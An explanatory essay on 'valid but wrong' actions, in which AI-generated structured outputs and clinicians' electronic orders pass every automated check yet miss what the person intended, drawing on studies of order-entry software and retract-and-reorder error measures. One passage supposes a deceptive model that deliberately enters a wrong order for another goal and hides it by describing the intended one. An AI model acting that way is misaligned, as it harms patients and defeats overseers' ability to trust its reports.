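# When an AI turns a request into an action that is valid but wrong

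## What is a valid but wrong action?

A valid but wrong action passes every automatic test a computer system applies to it but isn't what the person meant. People made such mistakes before language models existed. For example, a doctor who clicks one line too low in a list of patients places an order that looks normal but is for the wrong patient. These mistakes can now also happen when a language model turns a typed or spoken request into something that software can carry out, such as a database query, a hospital order or a formal statement in mathematics. Researchers call the translation of ordinary language into formal language semantic parsing, and it can go wrong without producing anything that looks like an error.

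Suppose a clinician says, on the first of December, "order an X-ray of Mrs. Ortiz's left knee for tomorrow", and the hospital's model emits this:

```
{
  "type": "imaging_order",
  "patient_id": "ortiz-4471",
  "study": "knee X-ray",
  "side": "right",
  "date": "2026-12-02",
  "ordered_by": "dr-lee",
  "reason": "acute knee joint pain"
}
```

Everything in the output is correct except the side. It is written in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values. Model output in a fixed machine-readable form like this is called structured output. It is often a tool call, which names a function in another program and supplies the values to run it with. The intent is what the clinician wanted done, including anything left unsaid because the context made it clear. A translation is faithful if it means what the original request meant, and this one is unfaithful because it gives the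 wrong side.

### What each check reads

Clinicians place orders through hospital software called an order entry system (CPOE). Before the knee order can leave this system, it has to pass a series of constraint checks. A constraint check is any automatic test of an action against syntax, types, permitted values, existing records or rules. HL7, which develops the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, publishes a list of what such checks cover. The knee order can go through them one by one.

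A syntax check covers punctuation. The order passes because its braces close and its quotation marks pair up, so the text parses. A schema check compares the order's field names and types with a schema, which is a formal description of the fields an order must have and the type of value each one takes. The order passes because it has exactly the required fields (patient, study, side and date) and the date field contains a date. The check on permitted values compares each entry with a list. The order's entry for the side is "right", which passes because the list allows "left" and "right".

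Then the software checks the order against its records. Patient ortiz-4471 exists, the radiology department offers knee X-rays, and Dr. Lee is allowed to order them. HL7 classes these checks as business rules, along with the search for duplicate orders.

The last checks are clinical rules, which draw on medical knowledge. HL7's *CDS Hooks Library* specifies what the ordering software sends to such a rule when a clinician is about to sign. The package contains an identifier for the user, one for the patient, optionally one for the hospital visit, and the draft orders. A rule can use the identifiers to consult the patient's record and might object that Mrs. Ortiz is pregnant or had the same X-ray on Monday, but no field in the package contains what the clinician said.

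Real orders can also be valid but wrong. HL7 Australia's *AU Core Implementation Guide* included two sample X-ray orders for a patient named Wang Li, one for the left knee and one for the right. Both follow the same rules and give the same reason, acute knee joint pain, which doesn't specify a side. A checker that rejected either order would be rejecting a published example. Each sample records the side twice, in the code for the study and in a description of the body part, so a rule could catch an order in which the two disagree. But a model that has misread the request may well get both wrong together. The format's "intent" field doesn't help, because its value in these samples is just "order".

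HL7 describes every method of automatic validation as incomplete and makes human inspection the final arbiter. But the inspector compares the order with the specification, so a careful inspector who never heard the conversation would also approve the order for the wrong knee.

### Constrained decoding

Many systems now enforce the schema while the model is writing, rather than after the output is finished. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In constrained decoding, software first converts the schema into a grammar. At each step, it uses the text so far to work out which tokens could come next in a valid output, then sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example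 of a simple JSON grammar in which only a quotation mark, which starts a field name, or a closing brace, which leaves the object empty, can follow an opening brace.

When the model reaches the side of Mrs. Ortiz's knee, it can only choose "left" or "right". Suppose that without any constraint it would have given "right" a probability of 0.6, "left" 0.3, and all other tokens a combined 0.1. Constrained decoding removes the other tokens and rescales "right" to about 0.67 and "left" to about 0.33, so the model is still twice as likely to choose the wrong knee.

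Companies that sell structured outputs acknowledge that a response can fit the schema and still be wrong. In *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), OpenAI reported that a newly trained model matched complex schemas in 93% of tests on its own and in 100% with constrained decoding. It also warned that the values inside the JSON could still be mistaken. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Structured outputs*, guarantees valid syntax, correct field types and the presence of required fields. In its own *Structured outputs*, Google tells developers to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, distinguishes valid format from a correct call and found that constrained decoding mainly affects the format.

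An example in OpenAI's announcement also happens to show that a query can fit a strict schema and still be wrong. A user asks for all their orders from May of last year that arrived late, and the model has to call a query function. The schema fixes the table and limits the model to listed columns and six comparison operators. A late order is one whose delivery date is greater than its expected delivery date. If the model uses "less than" instead, the query finds orders that came early. If it leaves out the condition on the month, the list is too long, and if it picks May of the wrong year, the list contains different orders. Each of these wrong queries fits the schema, runs and returns an ordinary table of orders. Engineers call a failure that produces a normal-looking result and no error message a silent failure.

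### Why the action alone cannot settle it

All the checks on the knee order took the same two inputs, the action a and the state s of the system, meaning its records, catalogues, permissions and rules. We can call such a validator V(a, s). I(r, c) is the set of actions that would satisfy the intent behind a request r made in context c. An action a is valid but wrong when V(a, s) accepts it but it is not in I(r, c).

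Let r₁ be a request for the left knee and r₂ a request for the right knee, both proper for Mrs. Ortiz today, and let a be the right-knee order. The order is correct after r₂ but wrong after r₁. V receives the same pair (a, s) both times, so it must return the same verdict. If it accepts, it lets the mistake through after r₁, and if it rejects, it blocks a correct order after r₂. Adding rules won't help, because each new rule still depends only on a and s. A validator that never blocks a correct order must therefore accept every action that somebody could properly have requested in that state.

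How much this leaves open depends on what s contains. If the record shows that surgeons amputated Mrs. Ortiz's right leg, an X-ray order for her right knee can't be proper, and an ordinary rule can refuse it. The case is harder if the record mentions pain in her left knee. A right-knee order is then less likely but could still be proper, since a clinician may want the healthy knee for comparison. The validator can only rely on probabilities here, so it will catch some mistakes but will also interrupt some correct orders.

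Several recent validators for AI tool calls have exactly the form V(a, s). The "Schema Gate" in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) checks a call's arguments against the tool's schema, and accepts the call when the required fields are present and the types and listed values match. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) tests whether the function exists and whether the argument names and data types are correct. *Gecko* (2026) also uses a language model for part of the check, but that model receives only the tool call and the schema, so the check still has the form V(a, s). The model's instructions ask for common-sense range checks (a clock hour should lie between 0 and 12) and tell it to count an argument as valid when in doubt. Those two inputs would give even the most capable model no grounds to reject "right".

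Separating r₁ from r₂ requires a check of the form W(r, c, a, s), which also takes the request or its context as input. *Agent Seer* (2026) describes a check of this type, a language model that scores whether the values in a call have a basis in the user's query or in earlier results, and separately scores their data types. Storing the clinician's sentence with the order doesn't remove the need for W, because a rule that reads the stored sentence is itself a check of this form.

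Any such check has to interpret language. A crude one could search the request for "left" and the order for "right" and raise an alarm when it finds both. But it would raise a false alarm over a correct left-knee order whose instructions included "right away", and it would miss an order for the wrong knee if the clinician had said "the knee she fell on". Handling these cases takes the same skill as translating the request into an order, so the check can fail in the same ways as the model it is checking.

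### Failures that look similar

Research on human error separates execution errors from planning errors. In an execution error, the plan is right but the person does something else, as when a doctor picks the wrong patient from a list. In a planning error, the person does what they planned but the plan is bad, as when a doctor orders a dose without accounting for the patient's failing kidneys. A rule that compares doses with kidney function can catch the bad dose, but no such rule can compare an order with what the doctor intended.

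The right-knee order is the machine counterpart of an execution error, and errors of this kind are the main subject here. The parallel is loose in one respect, because a doctor whose hand slips knew which patient they wanted, whereas a model may have misread the request or written the order wrongly, and an observer often can't tell which. In either case, the clinician's plan was right and the system entered something else.

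Malformed output is a different and easier problem, because something visibly breaks. Chen, Song and Li (2026), in *TAHOE*, a system that translates questions into the database language SQL, distinguish errors by where the evidence for them comes from. The database rejects a query with a syntax error, but a query with a semantic error runs and returns the wrong data, and finding it takes either a known right answer or a person who checks. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, add an intermediate class of calls that fit the schema but fail when run, for instance because a file doesn't exist. They call well-formed calls that don't suit the task "semantic misuse", a category a little broader than valid but wrong actions because it includes pointless repetition. To count such calls, they in effect had to supply the intent by hand, writing down which sequences of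 calls would be acceptable for each task.

A bad request carried out correctly is not a valid but wrong action either. If the clinician misread the chart and wants the left knee when the right one hurts, a left-knee order is faithful to that intent, and the mistake is in the plan. If the clinician instead means "right" but says "left", and the model writes "left", the order is wrong by the definition above because it misses the intent. Comparing the order with the words of the request would not reveal the error. Only the context, such as a note about the right knee, could reveal it.

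A wrong order is deliberate deception only if the model represents the request correctly and enters something else to serve some other goal. One line in a log can't show whether the model deceived or mistranslated, and both kinds of order pass constraint checks. They need different remedies, though, because asking a model to explain its order in plain words may expose a misreading, but a deceptive model could describe the order it was supposed to write.

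### When a request has several reasonable readings

The error in Mrs. Ortiz's case is clear because it confuses the left knee with the right. Many requests are less definite. If the clinician says "tomorrow" at half past midnight on a night shift, it could mean the day that has just begun or the one after it. And if the request is only "get Mrs. Ortiz a knee X-ray", the order form may still require a side. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, requires every field in a schema to be marked as required, so the model will put some value there unless the developer has allowed an empty one.

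Chen and colleagues describe a database example in which someone asks for the "top product" and the model writes a query that returns a single row. If two products tie for first, the query drops one. Chen and colleagues count this as an error because their user wanted ties included, but the same query would suit a user who needs one product to put on a poster. Their design allows for such differences by storing competing readings of the same phrase and ranking them by how recent they are and how well each has worked before.

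A workable standard for "wrong" is what the person would say if shown the alternatives. Their answer determines what belongs in the set I(r, c) in the notation above. If a user sees the two product lists and immediately picks the one with the tie, they already had a definite intent but didn't spell it out, so the single-row query was wrong. If the user says either list will do, both queries were right.

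The standard is hard to apply. Nobody can ask every user about every action, and the way a system presents the alternatives can influence the user's choice. Some users will also have had no view about ties until someone asked. In that case the query didn't go against their intent, because they had none about ties, but they can fairly complain that the system picked an interpretation without asking.

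## Which wrong orders get past a hospital's ordering software?

A hospital's ordering software can flag an order only if it breaks a rule the hospital has switched on. Some wrong orders get through because nobody installed the rule that would have caught them, and others, like the X-ray of Mrs. Ortiz's right knee, get through because no rule could have caught them. Studies often count both kinds in a single figure, so their figures need careful interpretation.

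### How the alerts work

In an order entry system, a doctor picks a patient, searches for a drug by name, and fills in or accepts a dose, a route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and a frequency. The software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. Allergy alerts compare the drug with the patient's listed allergies, and interaction alerts compare it with the patient's other drugs. Dose alerts appear when a single or daily dose exceeds a limit, and duplicate alerts appear when the patient already has an order for the same or a similar drug. More complex alerts use the patient's age, diagnoses or laboratory results.

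*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how most hospitals buy these rules from a specialist company and then adjust them. A hospital can decide how severe an interaction must be, or how far a dose must exceed the recommended one, before an alert appears. It can also switch off whole categories of alerts. One reason to do so is alert fatigue, in which doctors who see too many warnings start to dismiss them unread.

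Research at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston found that ordering software cut the rate of serious medication errors by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. The Leapfrog Group, an American organization that rates hospitals, cites this research in its *Factsheet* (2026).

### Errors that the software makes easier

*Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) describes 22 ways in which a hospital's ordering software made medication errors more likely. Ten came from information scattered across screens and computer systems, and twelve from an interface that didn't fit how the hospital worked. The researchers studied a 750-bed American teaching hospital from 2002 to 2004. They interviewed staff, ran five focus groups, followed doctors and nurses at work, and surveyed 261 junior doctors (88% of those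 they approached).

An ordering screen can lead doctors to order too low a dose. At one hospital, the screen listed each drug in the units that the pharmacy stocked. If patients usually took 20 or 30 mg of a drug but the pharmacy kept only 10 mg tablets, the screen listed 10 mg, and some doctors took that for the usual dose. In a survey, 73% of doctors said they had used the display in the previous three months to work out a low dose of an unfamiliar drug. A limit on high doses won't catch these orders, because the doses are too low.

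The interface also made it easy to order for the wrong patient. It listed patients alphabetically, in small type, and left the patient's name off some screens. Fifty-five percent of the doctors had had trouble telling which patient they were ordering for, and 23 percent had it at least a few times a week. A doctor using a terminal where a colleague was still logged in could also order a drug for one of the colleague's patients.

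Koppel and colleagues found that some patients waited an extra 24 hours for a drug or test because an intern entered the order after midnight. The doctor had planned it for 7 a.m. the next day, but by the time the intern entered "tomorrow", the word meant a day later, which was a valid date but the wrong one.

American Medical News (2005) reported that supporters of the technology objected that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had studied it at only one hospital, which no longer used it. Koppel and colleagues had partly addressed this in their paper, noting that the system once held as much as 60% of the market. They also acknowledged that their survey relied on doctors' memories and covered only 10 of the 22 problems, and that they had not compared the software with paper orders. Pharmacists at the hospital reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. The research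 is good evidence that these problems existed, but it can't show how many patients received a wrong drug.

### Trying wrong orders on working systems

A team of American pharmacists and doctors examined newer systems in a 2015 study. They started with MEDMARX, a database where hospitals voluntarily report medication errors. Of 1.04 million reports from 2003 to 2010, 63,040 listed order entry as a contributing cause. Three pharmacists read 10,060 of these, including all 191 in which a patient was harmed, and sorted them using 101 codes for what went wrong, 67 for why, and 73 for what might have prevented it. Common errors included wrong doses, missing or mistaken directions, badly timed orders, wrong drugs and wrong patients.

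When two pharmacists coded the same report, they agreed on what had happened only 66% of the time, and only about half of the reports contained enough detail to establish the software's role. Voluntary reports also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported.

In the second half of the research, the team ran an experiment with 21 scenarios based on the reports. Eighteen were wrong orders, and three were correct but complicated ones, such as a steroid dose that shrinks over several days. The team tested 13 ordering systems at 16 sites, including those of the leading vendors, by asking doctors who used each system to enter the orders for test patients. The doctors knew which orders were wrong and tried to place them anyway, using whatever methods they normally would.

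They succeeded with 298 of 375 wrong orders, or 79.5%. The team classed 28.0% as easy, meaning that the software accepted the order with no warning and no extra steps. Another 28.3% needed only a minor workaround, such as changing a default dose, and also drew no warning. (These two percentages appear to use a slightly smaller total of about 357 orders.)

Only 26.6% of the wrong orders produced a warning about the actual mistake. Of those warnings, 69% were passive, meaning they only displayed information or were easy to dismiss. Another 29% forced the doctor to find a way around them, but the order still went through. Because warnings blocked so few orders outright, most of the orders that doctors failed to place probably failed for another reason, such as a form with no way to enter them.

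Testers successfully ordered 60 mL of insulin instead of 60 units in 75% of attempts, which at the usual strength is a hundredfold overdose. A thousandfold overdose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, drew no specific warning in 37.5% of attempts. Testers also succeeded in 87.5% of attempts to order pioglitazone, a diabetes drug that can worsen heart failure, for patients who had heart failure. One system gave no alerts at all. Its staff had turned them off for an upgrade several months earlier and forgotten to turn them back on, and nobody noticed until the test.

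All of these orders break a clinical rule that a hospital could have installed. Most of the scenarios that the team described, which included allergies and missing parts of an order, also break such a rule. But if patients commonly take a drug either once or twice a day, an order with the wrong frequency breaks no rule and is wrong only because the doctor intended the other. The 79.5% includes both kinds of failure and probably reflects missing or weak rules more than errors that no rule could catch. It is also not the share of wrong orders that reach patients, because the testers were trying to get the orders through and no pharmacist reviewed the results.

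### Scores since 2015

The best recent evidence comes from a test that the Leapfrog Group runs every year, which almost 3,000 American hospitals took in 2024. Each hospital enters about a dozen fictitious patients into its own system. A doctor then enters a set of mostly dangerous drug orders for these patients and records what the software shows. Almost all of the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died, according to *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018.

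Co and colleagues used the test to separate the quality of the rules from the way hospitals set them up. They took one company's rule set, Medi-Span, switched on every alert and ran it outside any hospital. It scored 94%. The hospitals that used the same product averaged 61.1% in 2017, 65.7% in 2018 and 68.8% in 2019. The gap was largest for alerts that depend on the patient's age or diagnoses:

| What the alert checks | Every alert on | Hospital average, 2018 |
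|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Age | 100% | 22% |

Two of the authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which would benefit if configuration were blamed. But results from the 2024 test also point to configuration. In one group of 16 hospitals that used the same health record software and the same supplier of rules, scores ranged from 26% to 89%.

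Hospitals did better than the bare product on routes, likely in part because many of them remove dangerous routes from the menu. Some let doctors order the cancer drug vincristine only for injection into a vein, because injecting it into the spinal fluid can kill. This works much like constrained decoding, since a doctor can't choose an option that isn't there. But it only helps with values that are wrong for every patient, so it can't prevent an order to X-ray the wrong knee, because some patients need the left knee X-rayed and others need the right.

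*New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* reports that 66% of hospitals met the Leapfrog Group's order entry standard in 2018 and 90% in 2025. But according to the group's factsheet, the software has to alert doctors to only 60% of the test's errors, so a hospital can pass even if its software misses the other 40%.

The test also leaves out the errors that matter most here, which are orders for the wrong patient or the wrong side. The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) lists eight categories of order. Seven cover dangerous prescriptions, such as a tenfold overdose of a heart drug or a sedative for a patient over 65. The eighth covers low-priority drug combinations that should not set off a warning, because needless warnings contribute to alert fatigue. It is hard to see how this kind of test could cover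 a wrong patient or side. A sensible drug for the wrong person would look just like the harmless orders the test includes as controls, and a hospital that reports too many alerts on those controls has its result thrown out.

### How a right plan becomes a wrong order

Ordering software lets a doctor pick a drug from a list instead of writing its name, and neighboring drugs on the list may have only their first letters in common. For *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, Savage, Cornford and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 staff at an English hospital. Pharmacy staff there described doctors who had ordered the drug next to the one they wanted. One ordered methotrexate, which treats cancer and severe arthritis, instead of methotrimeprazine, a sedating antipsychotic. Another ordered ethamsylate, for bleeding, instead of ethambutol, for tuberculosis. The staff thought doctors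 would have been very unlikely to make these mistakes when prescribing by hand.

Savage and colleagues also had a pharmacist review the records of 75 patients at the same hospital. When the pharmacist found a wrong drug or strength, they couldn't tell from the record whether the doctor had clicked on the wrong line or hadn't known the right choice. The pharmacist found no wrong-patient orders, although staff described one in the interviews, along with several near misses. With only 75 patients, that could be chance, but one would also expect it because the records showed what the doctors ordered and not what they had meant to order.

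Picking the wrong item from a drop-down list seems to be a familiar error to most people who prescribe on screens. Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020) interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a hospital in the English West Midlands for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, and 18 of them mentioned this error. The hospital's software suggested a drug after the first few letters, and the interviewees said it was easy to accept the wrong suggestion, especially on a touch screen.

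Default values cause a related problem. One of the doctors had a patient who took a 10 mg tablet of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. The patient had trouble swallowing, so the team switched to a liquid, and the software filled in 5 mg three times a day. That raised the daily total from 10 mg to 15 mg without anyone deciding to raise it. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* (Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues, 2018) reports similar accounts from focus groups at two English hospitals, one of which used the same software. For the asthma drug Seretide, the menu listed inhaler types alphabetically, and doctors left the first one selected. Rules are poorly suited to catching a wrong default, because it is usually a normal value for the drug.

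Doctors can mix up patients even when they know who needs what. A senior doctor told Alshahrani and colleagues how a nurse might report that a patient's heart rate had reached 200 while the doctor had someone else's chart open. The doctor, still thinking about the first patient, would then prescribe a heart drug in the wrong chart. A junior doctor described hearing that bed 4 needed paracetamol and bed 5 needed codeine, and swapping the two drugs. Some prescribers admitted they had become complacent because they expected the software to stop a bad order, yet they also said they dismissed its warnings without really thinking about them.

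### Slips and bad plans

How often the plan is at fault depends on the type of error. *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations*, Adelman's 2022 report to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a project that searched order logs for orders that a clinician had quickly cancelled and replaced. Researchers phoned the clinician within six hours to ask what had happened. Among the errors confirmed in these interviews, 97% of wrong-patient orders were execution errors. The clinician had clicked on the wrong name, or had been interrupted and carried on in the wrong chart. Execution errors also accounted for 70% of mix-ups between a fixed schedule and "as needed", often because the clinician had left a default schedule in place. But 62% to 69% of wrong doses, frequencies and routes were planning errors, mostly because the clinician hadn't adjusted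 the order for the patient's weight, age, laboratory results or other illnesses.

Rules can in principle catch many of these planning errors, because the patient's record often contains the fact the clinician overlooked. The low scores for age and diagnosis alerts suggest that hospitals could catch many more of them.

Whether an error is one of planning or execution doesn't always determine whether software can catch it. A slip of the finger that turns 10 mg into 1,000 mg is an execution error, and an ordinary dose limit will catch it. Adelman also counts a clinician's forgetting to hold a drug until a test result comes back as an execution error, and a rule could check for the result. A doctor who relies on a patient's faulty memory of a dose has a bad plan, but the order may break no rule.

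Wrong-patient orders are the hardest for rules to catch, because the order may be reasonable for the patient who gets it. If a doctor swaps the painkillers for beds 4 and 5, the software will raise an alert only if one of the patients has, say, an allergy to the new drug or takes another drug that interacts with it. Adelman's figures fit this. The clinicians who placed the orders caught 93% of the wrong-patient errors themselves, while pharmacists and other colleagues caught a substantial share of the wrong doses, frequencies and routes. A pharmacist can see from the record that a dose is too high for a patient's kidneys, but may find nothing there to show that the doctor meant the order for the patient in the next bed. The 93% is probably too high, because the project could only find orders that the clinician cancelled within half an hour, so it missed any wrong-patient order that the doctor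 never noticed.

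## How can errors that set off no alarm be counted?

For years, hospitals could count wrong-patient orders only if staff reported them. An analysis of voluntary reports from 2003 found an average of nine per hospital. Adelman's 2022 report gives this as a yearly figure, while the *Measure Worksheet* from NQF, an American organization that endorses measures of healthcare quality, gives it as the total for seven months. Either way, the average is about one a month.

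Staff at NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital group, used to report about six wrong-patient orders a year. When the group began searching its order logs automatically, it found 10,000 in a year, according to AHRQ's *Automated Retract-and-Reorder Measures to Improve Medication Safety*. The search needs no medical rules because it looks for the traces clinicians leave when they correct their own mistakes.

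### Retract-and-reorder

A doctor who orders a blood test for the wrong patient and then notices will usually cancel the order and place it again for the right one. The retract-and-reorder measure searches the log for this sequence:

1. A clinician places an order for a patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places the same order for a different patient.

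The rate is the number of these events divided by the total number of orders. Lambert (2022), in *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems*, also excludes events where someone orders the same thing for the first patient within 24 hours, presumably because that patient needed it after all.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, introduced the measure and tested whether the events it flagged were real errors. Researchers telephoned clinicians soon after the software flagged an event and asked what had happened. Of 223 events, 170 were wrong-patient orders. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged events that were real errors, was therefore 76.2% (95% confidence interval about 71% to 82%).

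The team then applied the measure to orders from all of 2009 and arrived at 5,246 wrong-patient orders, or 58 per 100,000. One in six clinicians had placed such an order, and one in 37 hospitalized patients had received one meant for someone else. These figures cover four hospitals, but Lambert attributes them to one, probably because all four belonged to Montefiore Medical Center in New York.

It is less clear whether the 5,246 includes false alarms. NQF describes them as orders that the measure identified. If they are raw flags, 76.2% of them, or about 4,000, were real errors, a rate of 44 per 100,000 orders. But Adelman and colleagues present 5,246 as an estimate of the orders placed on wrong patients, so they may have already removed the false alarms. In that case the search flagged about 6,900 events, or 76 per 100,000. The second reading fits better with NQF's range of 72 to 163 flagged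 events per 100,000 orders at four hospital organizations, including Montefiore. On either reading, the log search found far more errors than voluntary reports ever had.

### How long to wait for a correction

The 10-minute limits are a choice, and Adelman's later project also tested a looser limit. It repeated the telephone check in a different hospital group with different ordering software. With the original limits, 188 of 245 flagged events were real errors, a positive predictive value of 76.7%, almost the same as the first result. When the researchers allowed up to 30 minutes for the cancellation, the total rose to 329 flagged events, of which 212 were real errors, and the positive predictive value fell to 64.4%.

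The longer window added 84 events, but only 24 of them were errors, so when a clinician took between 10 and 30 minutes to cancel, the event was usually a false alarm. Clinicians place the same common orders for many patients, and some of these sequences are coincidences. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians who cancelled a duplicate order and then happened to place the same order for another patient.

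A longer window works better for finding errors in how often a patient should take a drug. Spector and colleagues compared several windows. With 5 minutes to cancel and 2 to reorder, 72 of 80 events were real errors (90%). With 30 minutes to cancel and 10 to reorder, 130 of 151 were real (86%), and the number of events in the full log more than doubled, from 5,643 to 13,186. When a clinician cancels a drug and reorders it for the same patient with only the frequency changed, something was probably wrong with the first order.

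### Doses, routes and frequencies

The same search can detect a change in any part of an order. If the patient and drug stay the same but the dose changes from 20 mg to 40 mg, the software flags a possible wrong dose. Adelman's report also suggests a version for imaging, which would flag cases where a clinician cancels a scan of one side of the body and orders the other side. That would catch the order for Mrs. Ortiz's right knee if the clinician noticed the mistake.

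Such searches have plenty of material. Spector and colleagues examined 21.4 million orders that clinicians in one hospital group placed in 2018. The clinicians cancelled 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. In 112,114 cases they reordered with some detail changed, and in 11,537 they placed the order for a different patient.

For the newer measures, Adelman's team searched a copy of the order database every half hour. When the search found a match, a program prepared a questionnaire with the details of both orders for the researcher telephoning the clinician. The researchers asked open questions, such as why the clinician had cancelled the order, so that clinicians didn't have to begin by admitting a mistake. Two clinicians then independently judged whether each event was an error, and a third settled disagreements. If a judge was unsure, the event counted as a false alarm.

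The results below allow 30 minutes for the cancellation and 10 for the new order. The last column gives early results from a second brand of health record software.

| What changed | Events checked | Real errors | Positive predictive value | In the second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 279 | 214 | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Frequency | 118 | 103 | 87.3% | 80.8% |
| Route | 108 | 92 | 85.2% | 80.0% |
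| Fixed schedule or "as needed" | 51 | 40 | 78.4% | not yet tested |

False alarms usually had ordinary explanations. A laboratory result had arrived after the first order, the pharmacy didn't stock that tablet, or the clinician had come to prefer the second of two reasonable versions. The researchers removed some of these by refining the search, for example by ignoring dose changes of less than 10% and no longer flagging a 40 mg order that a clinician had replaced with two of 20 mg. The size of a change can also help distinguish corrections from other changes. Spector and colleagues note that a change in insulin from 29 units to 30 may be a matter of convenience, whereas a change from 3 to 30 is likely to be a correction.

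Some of the real errors in this table aren't valid but wrong actions in the sense used here, because the judges also counted planning errors. These made up most of the confirmed errors in dose, frequency and route, so only about a quarter of the flagged dose changes were execution errors. About three-quarters of the flagged wrong-patient orders (with the original 10-minute limits) were execution errors, because nearly all the confirmed errors in that group were. The wrong-patient measure is therefore a much cleaner count of orders that nobody meant to place.

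### Errors that nobody noticed

If nobody notices an error, nobody cancels the order, and the log contains nothing for the search to find. Suppose clinicians place N wrong-patient orders in a year and notice and correct a share c of them in time. The measure can find at most N × c real errors. If N is 1,000 and c is 0.8, it can find at most 800.

In Adelman's interviews, clinicians had caught 93% of wrong-patient errors themselves, but for this reason their true catch rate could be far lower. Suppose clinicians make 1,000 such errors. They notice 93 on their own and correct another 7 after a colleague speaks up, while the other 900 go unnoticed. The interviews would still give 93%, although clinicians had caught only 9.3% of their errors on their own. The search also misses every error that a pharmacist cancelled directly, because it requires the same person to place and cancel the order.

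One member of the NQF committee that reviewed the measure raised a similar objection. By definition, it counts only errors that somebody caught and corrected, so its relation to the errors that reach patients is unclear. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses errors that harm patients, but reply that caught errors have the same causes as harmful ones and are up to 100 times as common, which gives researchers enough cases to study. Their argument is persuasive for the moment when the error occurs, since a doctor who clicks on the wrong name doesn't yet know whether they will notice. But the errors that people notice may differ from the rest. A doctor who orders a pregnancy test for an elderly man will probably see the problem sooner than one who orders a routine blood test for the wrong middle-aged woman.

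Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, tried to estimate how many errors get through. Among 293,039 orders for scans that used radiation, they found 148 that clinicians had retracted and reordered for another patient, and 3 that had led to a scan of the wrong patient. They concluded that 2% of wrong-patient orders reached the patient. But the 3 came from a state reporting system, which includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported. Neither count includes unnecessary scans that nobody recognized as errors, so the 2% is best read as a minimum.

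A safety team also can't tell from changes in the count alone whether a hospital is making fewer errors. In the earlier example, clinicians notice 80% of 1,000 errors, so the count is 800. The count would fall to 400 if the hospital halved its errors, but also if it made just as many errors and its clinicians, now busier, noticed only 40% of them.

### Orders dropped before signing

Clinicians sometimes notice a mistake while filling in an order and close it without signing, so there is nothing to cancel. The abandon-and-reorder measure looks for these cases by flagging an unsigned order when the clinician orders the same drug for another patient within 10 minutes of starting the first order. A second version looks for wrong drugs by flagging an unsigned order when the clinician soon orders a drug with a similar name for the same patient. It uses a numerical score for how alike the two names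 look and sound.

Ordering software doesn't necessarily keep a record of an order that nobody signed, so Lambert's team had to add a silent alert. Clinicians never saw the alert, but it made a log entry whenever they selected one of the drugs under study. At one hospital, somebody accidentally set it to run only on orders from prepared bundles, and the team had to leave that hospital out of its count of abandoned orders.

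Most abandoned orders are probably not errors. *Abandoned Inpatient Orders* (2026) examined 6.8 million medication orders at two hospital groups and found that clinicians had abandoned 11.2% at one and 25.0% at the other. The groups recorded orders differently, so the percentages aren't comparable. More than half of the abandoned orders reappeared within 24 hours, which suggests that many clinicians had been interrupted or had changed the sequence of their tasks. The additional conditions about the second patient or the similar name are meant to separate mistakes from the much larger number of orders abandoned for other reasons.

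A change in the count can be hard to interpret. Lambert's team introduced an alert that prompted clinicians for a diagnosis when a patient's record gave no reason for a drug. Wrong-patient abandonments then rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders, and Lambert took the rise as a gain in safety, reasoning that each abandonment was a mistake the clinician had caught. Adelman and colleagues, who had tested prompts to confirm the patient's identity, took a fall in retractions as a gain. Both could be right, since one alert may help people notice errors and the other may prevent them. But if Lambert's alert was helping clinicians catch errors before signing, fewer should have been left to retract afterwards, and the rate of wrong-patient retractions didn't change. Lambert suggests that abandonments and retractions may have different causes. Alternatively, the alert may have made some clinicians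 drop correct orders.

### Undoing, editing and rephrasing

People who use AI systems leave similar traces. A user who reverses an action that an AI agent has just taken is much like a doctor who retracts an order. A user who corrects a draft before approving it is closer to a doctor who abandons an order before signing it. A user who gets the wrong result may also ask again in different words.

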